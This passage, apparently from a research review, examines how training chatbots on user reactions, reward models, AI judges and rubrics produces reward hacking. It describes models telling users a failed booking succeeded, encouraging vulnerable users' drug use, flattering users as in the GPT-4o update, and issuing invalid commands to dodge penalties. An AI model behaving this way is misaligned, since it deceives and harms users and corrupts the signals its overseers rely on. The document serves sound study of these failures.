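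The classifier predicted hearts fairly well even after chat models were trained to raise its score. The score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The larger problem was that hearts are a poor measure of help. Han and colleagues found that the classifier was bad at telling factual answers from false ones, and that training on it mainly made the tone more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. If the helpfulness scores follow the usual preference formula, the fall from 1.53 to 1.28 means that annotators would prefer the version without the Love reward in about 56% of comparisons.

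Models trained to earn heart reactions said "bye" more often because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The goodbye and the heart both came from a conversation ending well, but training can only change the goodbye. The most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, a model trained on heart reactions answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been.

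Goodbyes were easy for researchers to count, but they probably account for little of the 28%. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone.

Pang's labels and Meta's hearts also had opposite effects on how often the chatbots asked questions. Choosing replies that would get an answer made BlenderBot ask more questions, while both models trained on Love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before. Rewarding continued conversation favours messages that keep people talking, but people leave Love reactions at the end of a conversation, so rewarding those favours messages that sound like an ending.

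A rating at the end of a chat also doesn't identify the message that earned it. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more turns or words a user would write in a conversation, but their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so they dropped these labels. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) addresses the same problem in systems that carry out tasks by using each user turn as evidence about the stretch of work just before it. Its results suggest that this helps when the user's reactions contain informative detail, but they don't show a general improvement.

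### Users who reward bad answers

Some people react well to answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models as the users. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which already had ordinary safety training, on the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

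In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, and after training it told them the booking had gone through. In another task, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and approved of being encouraged to give in. After training, the chatbot encouraged them and sometimes gave advice on how to do it.

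Most worryingly, the model learned to recognise these users when they were mixed with others who disliked such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Such a small share is enough because a model can learn to give harmful answers only to susceptible users. Suppose a harmful answer gains g points of reward from a susceptible user and loses l points with anyone else, and susceptible users make up a share p. Giving harmful answers to everybody changes the average reward by pg − (1 − p)l. With p = 0.02 and g = l = 1, that is −0.96, so training would discourage it. Giving them only to susceptible users changes the average by pg, or +0.02. This change is positive however small p is, so training would favour it if conversations contain enough clues to tell the two groups apart.

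Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking task, however, the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

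Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful answers. Many of the susceptible users had descriptions implying they were gullible, although the result held without that clue. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common they are among real users.

Evidence from real people supports a milder version. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a radio report, describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues. They found that AI models sided with the poster in 51% of disputes where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. People trusted and preferred the affirming one, although it made them less willing to apologise.

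### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this preference on a far larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, readability similarly improved at the expense of accuracy.

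OpenAI had access to the data, but it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and newer training data, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment comparing the same update with and without the thumbs reward.

OpenAI's checks before release failed. The automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users, which the company judged partly by their thumbs ratings and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. Because the trial relied on thumbs ratings, it could hardly have revealed that they favoured flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over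 time.

User metrics can shape a chatbot even if nobody trains on them. The post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* likens releasing only the updates that retain more users to a step of reinforcement learning, since both keep changes that raise a number and discard the rest. This selection is much weaker than training because a company tests few updates, but it acts on everything about the model at once. Han and colleagues recommend using their Love score to decide which versions to release, but only alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

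The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase use. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they show how severe the harm could be when a chatbot agrees with somebody who is unwell.

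### Using what people write

A thumb or heart reaction conveys little of what a user could tell the system. Several newer methods use the content of the user's next message, because users often explain there what went wrong.

Peng and colleagues used a language model to grade WildChat users' satisfaction from their follow-up messages. After removing messages without a clear verdict, they trained reward models on the remaining 186,000 examples. On a test that compares correct answers with ones whose length and style are misleading, their larger model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight models trained in the usual way. It did worse than most of them on an older, more general test. They suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, which would make these complaints useful for reducing length bias.

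They also had to correct for people who complained when the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Their program found only 572 such complaints, but correcting for them raised the share of test cases in which their smaller model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, when the request was harmless, the model's accuracy in preferring the helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%.

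Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. They show the chatbot the user's next message and ask how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer if it had known what was coming. The training signal for a word is

log P(word | conversation, user's next message) − log P(word | conversation)

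where both probabilities also take into account the earlier words of the answer. In their example, a user asks for YES or NO only, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. Once the model has seen the objection, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them. The length of the objection earns nothing in itself.

Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one model's score on a test of following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on a general chat test from 49.3% to 51.9%. Another model gained 8 points on the chat test but lost about one point on difficult questions. These are modest improvements from data that companies usually throw away. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method produces the replies that best satisfy the user's unstated preferences. If users want agreement, the model should therefore learn to agree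 with them.

Researchers still disagree about how much users' comments help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of the comments improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that AI judges fail to detect the benefit. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% with the comment and 26% without. But when the large model fixed the problem only with the comment, an AI judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time.

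The real conversations are weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. Another AI judge counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the user's comment, which favours a model that has read the comment. Its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (kappa 0.24). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.81) on answers in which the researchers had a model plant a known error, so those results are stronger evidence. The large model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with a comment and 86.3% without, and the small one fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. However, the model that planted the errors also wrote the comments, so the comments were more reliable than a real user's would be.

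### What the user can see

The best case for learning from users of deployed systems comes from programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding assistant on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, the assistant's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a useful signal because programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work.

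The assistant still found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor discarded examples containing an invalid command, so the assistant learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem with simulated users. Some training tasks required the model to ask for missing information, and it began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations.

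Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done, because they object to it. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but much less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users rated highly, or for a booking that the user can't check.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how much this matters, using simulated users and very small models. Each model worked through 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In an online shop, models that learned from the true outcomes improved from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. Kongsilp then replaced the true outcomes with a program that judged success from users' reactions. Three of five models collapsed on the first night, after the program had misclassified one to three polite farewells as successes. One shopper had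 thanked the model warmly for trying, although it had bought nothing.

Interpreting users' reactions more accurately helped for a while. Kongsilp built a method that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five models then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. The models' lessons were still sound, and Kongsilp attributes the drop to having too few of them.

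In a customer service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The program read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Reading reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers didn't know that anything had gone wrong. Similarly, a student who believed a university chatbot's claim that their registration had gone through might thank it, but the university would have to check the registration record to find out whether the claim was true.

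## Scoring the system's own answers with reward models, AI judges and rubrics

Developers can grade each answer as soon as the system writes it, instead of relying on users' reactions. The grade is then based on the answer's text, so training can reinforce any feature of the text that raises the grade without making the answer better.

### How a reward model learns to prefer length

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference formula given earlier, the chance that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

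The procedure takes no account of why people chose an answer. Suppose the score is R = q + bn, where n is the answer's length, b is the reward per word, and q covers everything else the model has learned to recognise. For each pair, training changes b in proportion to

(1 − P) × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected answer)

where P is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded choice. At the start, P is about a half for every pair, so b rises if the preferred answers are longer on average. It makes no difference whether the extra words made those answers better.

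*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated good and bad replies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
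| Best bonus for the longer answer, if a model knew nothing else | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between its score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The bonuses follow from the preference formula. For WebGPT, for example, ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23.

The data favours longer answers only mildly, but the reward models' scores depend heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most pairs. In most of the pairs they became confident about, the longer answer was the preferred one, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. On WebGPT, the reward model was less than six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

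### What training on those scores changed

Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train versions of Llama-7B, a small language model by today's standards. Like most developers, they maximised the reward minus a penalty for drifting:

R − λ × D_KL

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

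Answers became longer on all three collections. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into narrow bands of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. They also trained models on a reward that ignored content altogether:

R* = 1 − |n/L − 1|

L is a target length, and the reward is highest when the answer is exactly that long. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A set of AI judges compared the results with the starting model's answers.

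| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of eight untrained drafts | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Only about 2% came from other changes, and that figure is imprecise because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. When the researchers increased the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept answers shorter, the share from other changes rose to 15%.

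Training on length alone did about as well as training on a reward model. The AI judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, since on WebGPT the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight drafts averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetition and padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the RLCD model's answers grew from 98 tokens to 163 and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

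A win rate of about 60% is therefore no evidence that a reward model has learned to score anything besides length. The experiment doesn't show that the longer answers were bad.

Newer reward models don't all prefer longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a wordier correct one averaging 477. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but often preferred the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

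### An AI judge that rewarded monologues

Developers can instruct an AI judge on what counts as a good answer. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used an AI judge to train a small language model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each prediction with the person's real reply. It gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for containing all the information in the reply.

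The judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 if the model could reason before replying, but the predictions became much worse. The table compares this method with training directly on the real replies. A log-probability closer to zero means the model gave the real reply a higher probability, and the win rate is how often two human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one.

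| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The win rates are the better evidence, because a model that settles into any narrow style will assign low probability to other people's wording. The annotators saw only 100 conversations per model, but chance is unlikely to explain zero wins.

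The model had learned to write long monologues, repeat recent lines, reaffirm what the other speaker had said and ask needless questions. It sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. These tricks can raise the completeness score because a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include what the person actually said, and nothing is deducted for the rest. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried adding a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

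They had checked the small judge beforehand on ordinary conversations, where its scores for meaning and completeness correlated at more than 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. They had also dropped two other measures, intention and style, because even Claude agreed only modestly with people on them. These checks could not show how the small judge would score the monologues that training later produced.

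The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. This is encouraging, but the model had learned to exploit the small judge's weaknesses. Only training against Claude would show whether Claude also has weaknesses a model can exploit.

### Judges that prefer a wrong answer with more in it

An invented detail, like length, can make an answer look more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies AI judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other gives a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined.

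Zou and colleagues call this *informativeness bias*. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. By that definition, a false answer can be informative, even though the user learns nothing about the park from a false name.

To measure the bias, the researchers split a set of human judgements by whether people had preferred the more informative-looking answer or the plainer one. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first group and 26.3% in the second. If the questions were merely hard, agreement would fall towards 50%, so 26.3% suggests a systematic preference for informative-looking answers. The 59-point gap between the groups shrank to 44.6 points when the researchers used only pairs of similar length, so length did not explain most of it.

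The bias was easy to miss because the plainer answer was better in only 32% of the pairs, so GPT-4o still had an overall accuracy of 66%. Removing the picture lowered that by only one point. The researchers relied on GPT-4o to label which answer looked more informative. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

Training on such a judge would encourage a policy to invent a detail when it should say "I don't know". Reward models can add to this problem. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

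### How a rubric adds up its criteria

A rubric is meant to make the grader's job more precise. Instead of asking for an overall verdict, the developer writes a list of criteria for each question, and an AI grader decides whether the answer meets each one. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ|w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader decides the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable features, and the second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights and earn the answer points when absent. The result lies between 0 and 1.

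Suppose a student asks the university's chatbot, "I missed the registration deadline yesterday. Can I still get in?" Late registration closes at five o'clock today. The table shows a possible rubric and two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that late registration closes at five today | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the late fee | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests talking to an advisor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
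| Explains how to check for unpaid bills | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions waiting lists | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Is polite and clear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **6/14 = 0.43** | **9/14 = 0.64** |

Answer B scores higher even though the student may read it and miss the deadline. The deadline already has more than a third of the total weight, but it would need a weight above 8 for answer A to score higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the general problem that a weighted sum lets extra criteria compensate for a failure on an essential one. AURA's score has the same weakness.

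Training also tends to favour easy criteria. Raising the chance of meeting a criterion by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard the criterion is. A model that often gets deadlines wrong can therefore increase its reward faster by always mentioning advisors than by learning to get deadlines right.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this incentive on medical questions. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how a rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. After training on such a reward, a small model replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria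 that doctors had written for the case. In another answer, the advice to call the emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to separate two causes of failure. A grader can wrongly mark criteria as met, or a rubric can leave out things that matter.

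They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on medical and science questions that came with rubrics. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but took no part in training.

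Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
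| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical runs with the weak grader, most of the new credit was eventually undeserved, according to the panel. Undeserved credit rose similarly in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the model exploits nothing new, because random grading mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. The rewards themselves are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak grader, the grader's reward kept rising, while the panel's levelled off at about 0.38 and ended at 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the same model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger grader finished at 0.316.

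The panel isn't a perfect standard either. Its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with medical experts, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel was therefore clearly better than GPT-4o-mini, but some of GPT-OSS-120B's "errors" may have been the panel's own mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of error, which were about equally common:

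- **Partial credit.** The criterion asks for the fee and the deadline, and the grader accepts an answer that gives only the fee.
- **Reading between the lines.** The answer never makes the required point, but the grader infers it from the context.
- **Loose matching.** The criterion asks for a particular fact, and the grader accepts something on the same subject.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many grading errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made each type of error in nearly the same proportions.

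The researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign than a panel of leading models. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, and then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

A Δ near zero means the model would write that way without seeing the rubric. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 and stopped improving at about the same time. But Δ measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

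### What the rubric leaves out

To test whether the rubrics described good answers, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. They used the model trained with the stronger grader, so grading errors had less effect on its training.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

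| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The rubrics had about 26 criteria per question. Criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

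During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13.4 points to the reward (0.902 × 14.9). The share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which subtracted about 0.2 points (0.086 × 2.0). The largest increase was for disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add disclaimers to almost any medical answer.

A better grader can't correct this imbalance, because even a perfect one would apply the same weights. It would give no credit for facts that weren't in the reply, but it would still give points for each extra relevant fact and deduct almost nothing for burying the important one. Better grading did reduce the loss of quality, though. In a comparison covering all the runs, the medical models' overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the stronger one. The science models' quality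 fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers had more errors mainly because they contained more claims. As the model met more presence criteria on a question, the total number of claims and the number of false ones both tended to rise, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

The panel's instructions for judging without a rubric based the correctness score on the number of false claims, regardless of the answer's length, with the lowest score for five or more. They also required the panel to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, since a patient could act on any of the false claims, but it means the judges' preference for the original model was not entirely unprompted.

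The result was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 407 of 718 comparisons with a clear winner (57%). Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. They describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline in quality as a correlation, and they did not test it by training a model on a more balanced rubric.

### Missing criteria or the way they add up

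*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal but attributes it mostly to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a smaller model on medical rubrics. Its coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

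Limiting answer length did little to help. One version of the model wrote answers 42% shorter and scored 27.1 for appropriateness. A short answer can still be filled with easy points. Grouping the same criteria, so that the model earned credit only for meeting a whole group, raised appropriateness to 34.9 and recovered about a third of the loss.

How the criteria are added up therefore matters even when their wording stays the same. But two-thirds of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of it. The two problems also make each other worse. In the student's case, answer B benefits because points for minor details can replace those for the deadline, and because the rubric has no penalty for irrelevant advice.

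Both studies rely on AI judges for their final evaluation, and those judges don't always agree. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge with no rubric preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons, and another preferred it in 90.3%. In the medical part, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons, so the evidence that rubric training can make answers worse is stronger there.

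### When a longer answer is better

The same kind of rubric training seems to have helped with creative and practical writing. Both judges preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why this result differs so much from the one in medicine, but they suggest the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Training also raised the small model's score from 51.8 to 62.9 on a test of research questions, where a broad answer is the goal.

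Many people want more than a minimal answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot answers. These people had said in a survey how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Length was not one of the seven, but it was at least as strongly related to their ratings as the text measures designed to capture those qualities. The typical answer had only 57 words, so there was often room for useful detail.

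People who asked for longer answers in their written comments gave length more weight in their ratings, and those who asked for shorter ones gave it less, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation. This suggests that the preference for length is partly real and not just a rater's mistake.

Length and quality can be almost impossible to separate in ordinary data. In 99.3% of the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was also the one the researchers had designed to be better. A reward model trained on such pairs could do very well by counting words. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers people preferred were longer without being reliably better on the criteria that matter for safety.

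Removing length from the score can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections that made reward models depend less on length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators preferred the longer answer. The right length depends on the question, so a fixed bonus or penalty per word will be wrong for some answers.

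## Testing whether a score tracks information

A designer who doesn't know in advance how long a good reply should be can still test whether a score rises with the information in a reply or just with its length. It makes sense to run the tests that need only old replies before those that need new participants, because they take less effort and a score that fails them isn't ready for the rest.

### Predicting the score from length

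The quickest test is to fit a straight line that predicts the score from word count and check its R², the share of the variation in scores that length accounts for. The informativeness measure in the game-trailer survey correlated with word count at 0.84, so its R² is about 0.7. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of automatic measures for answers to Reddit questions, the median R² was 0.073.

A low R² is only weak evidence in a score's favour, since random scores would also have an R² near 0. The result also applies only to the reply lengths in the data. *RECOM* prompted for replies of fewer than 50 words, but a policy in training may produce replies far longer than any the designer has seen.

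A high R² doesn't prove bias either, because better replies are often longer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 exam questions and grade all the answers against rubrics. Length and score correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 among answers to the same question. But across the six combinations of model and effort level, those that wrote more did not score higher, as would be expected if the graders favoured length.

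Asking the same model for answers of different lengths gives better evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) did this with two models and 406 clinical cases. The median answer grew from 506 characters in the concise version to 1,905 in the detailed version for one model, and from 824 to 2,519 for the other. Both models' scores rose. However, the detailed answers may also add sound medical content, so some of the rise may be deserved.

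*JudgmentBench* went further and reversed which text was longer. If the better text had 300 words and the weaker one 200, a model rewrote the weaker one to about 400 words. This still can't isolate length bias, because the longer rewrite may contain more useful analysis.

A correlation with length can also mislead, so a designer has to edit the replies to find out what a score responds to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two versions of an AI judge that scored the same texts differently, and found that length was among the strongest predictors of the gap. Shortening 24 of the texts by about 30%, while keeping every technical claim and number, changed the gap by only 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.21.

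### Adding filler and cutting content

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five AI judges on pairs made up of an answer and an edited version of it. For 50 pairs, a language model expanded a short answer without adding facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. For another 25, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. In the table, preference for length is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

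| Judge | Preference for length, simple prompt | Preference for length, elaborate prompt | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |

A judge that always picked the longer reply would score +1 on the expansion pairs and 100% on the cut pairs, so a high score in the last column means little by itself. Combined with a length preference near 0, it suggests that the judge penalizes missing content but neither rewards nor penalizes filler.

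The sample has only 50 pairs, so the standard error can be as large as 0.14, and the results for Claude and GPT-4o under the simple prompt are indistinguishable from no preference. In 16 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

The elaborate prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, and Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% on a separate set of 400 comparisons, but on the expansion pairs it moved Claude's preference towards longer answers. A designer should therefore repeat the filler test after every change to a judge's prompt, even one that brings the judge closer to human opinion.

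Other studies suggest better ways to build the pairs. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a model makes only the worse answer about 50% longer, so the judge always has a clear right choice. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple programs that repeat sentences, cut the ending, remove names or change numbers. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests its own score on irrelevant padding, repeated content, and new, relevant content. The score barely moved for the first two and rose much more for the third.

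The most useful test compares adding filler to a reply with adding new information, because a score that never changes would pass a test that used only filler. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scorer of written test responses and showed that length bias is avoidable. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer without changing their scores, and duplicating a response lowered its score slightly. Only adding new, meaningful information raised scores.

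The AURA survey chatbot's LSDE score fails this test in a worked example. "My advisor cancelled three meetings in October, so I registered late" scores about 0.38 before emotion is added. If the student writes the sentence twice, the extra words add 0.08 and the extra pronouns 0.07, raising the score to 0.52. Mentioning October adds about 0.10, so repeating the whole complaint raises the score more than saying when it happened.

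A score that is unaffected by the designer's filler may still reward another kind that emerges only in training, as the small judge did with monologues. People also need to check that the filler adds no information and that the edit hasn't damaged the answer. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators compared each of 250 padded answers with the original, looking for distorted facts or missing points.

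### Deleting what earned the point

An AI judge with a rubric can give points for things a reply doesn't contain. A designer can detect this by deleting the passage that should have earned a point and scoring the reply again.
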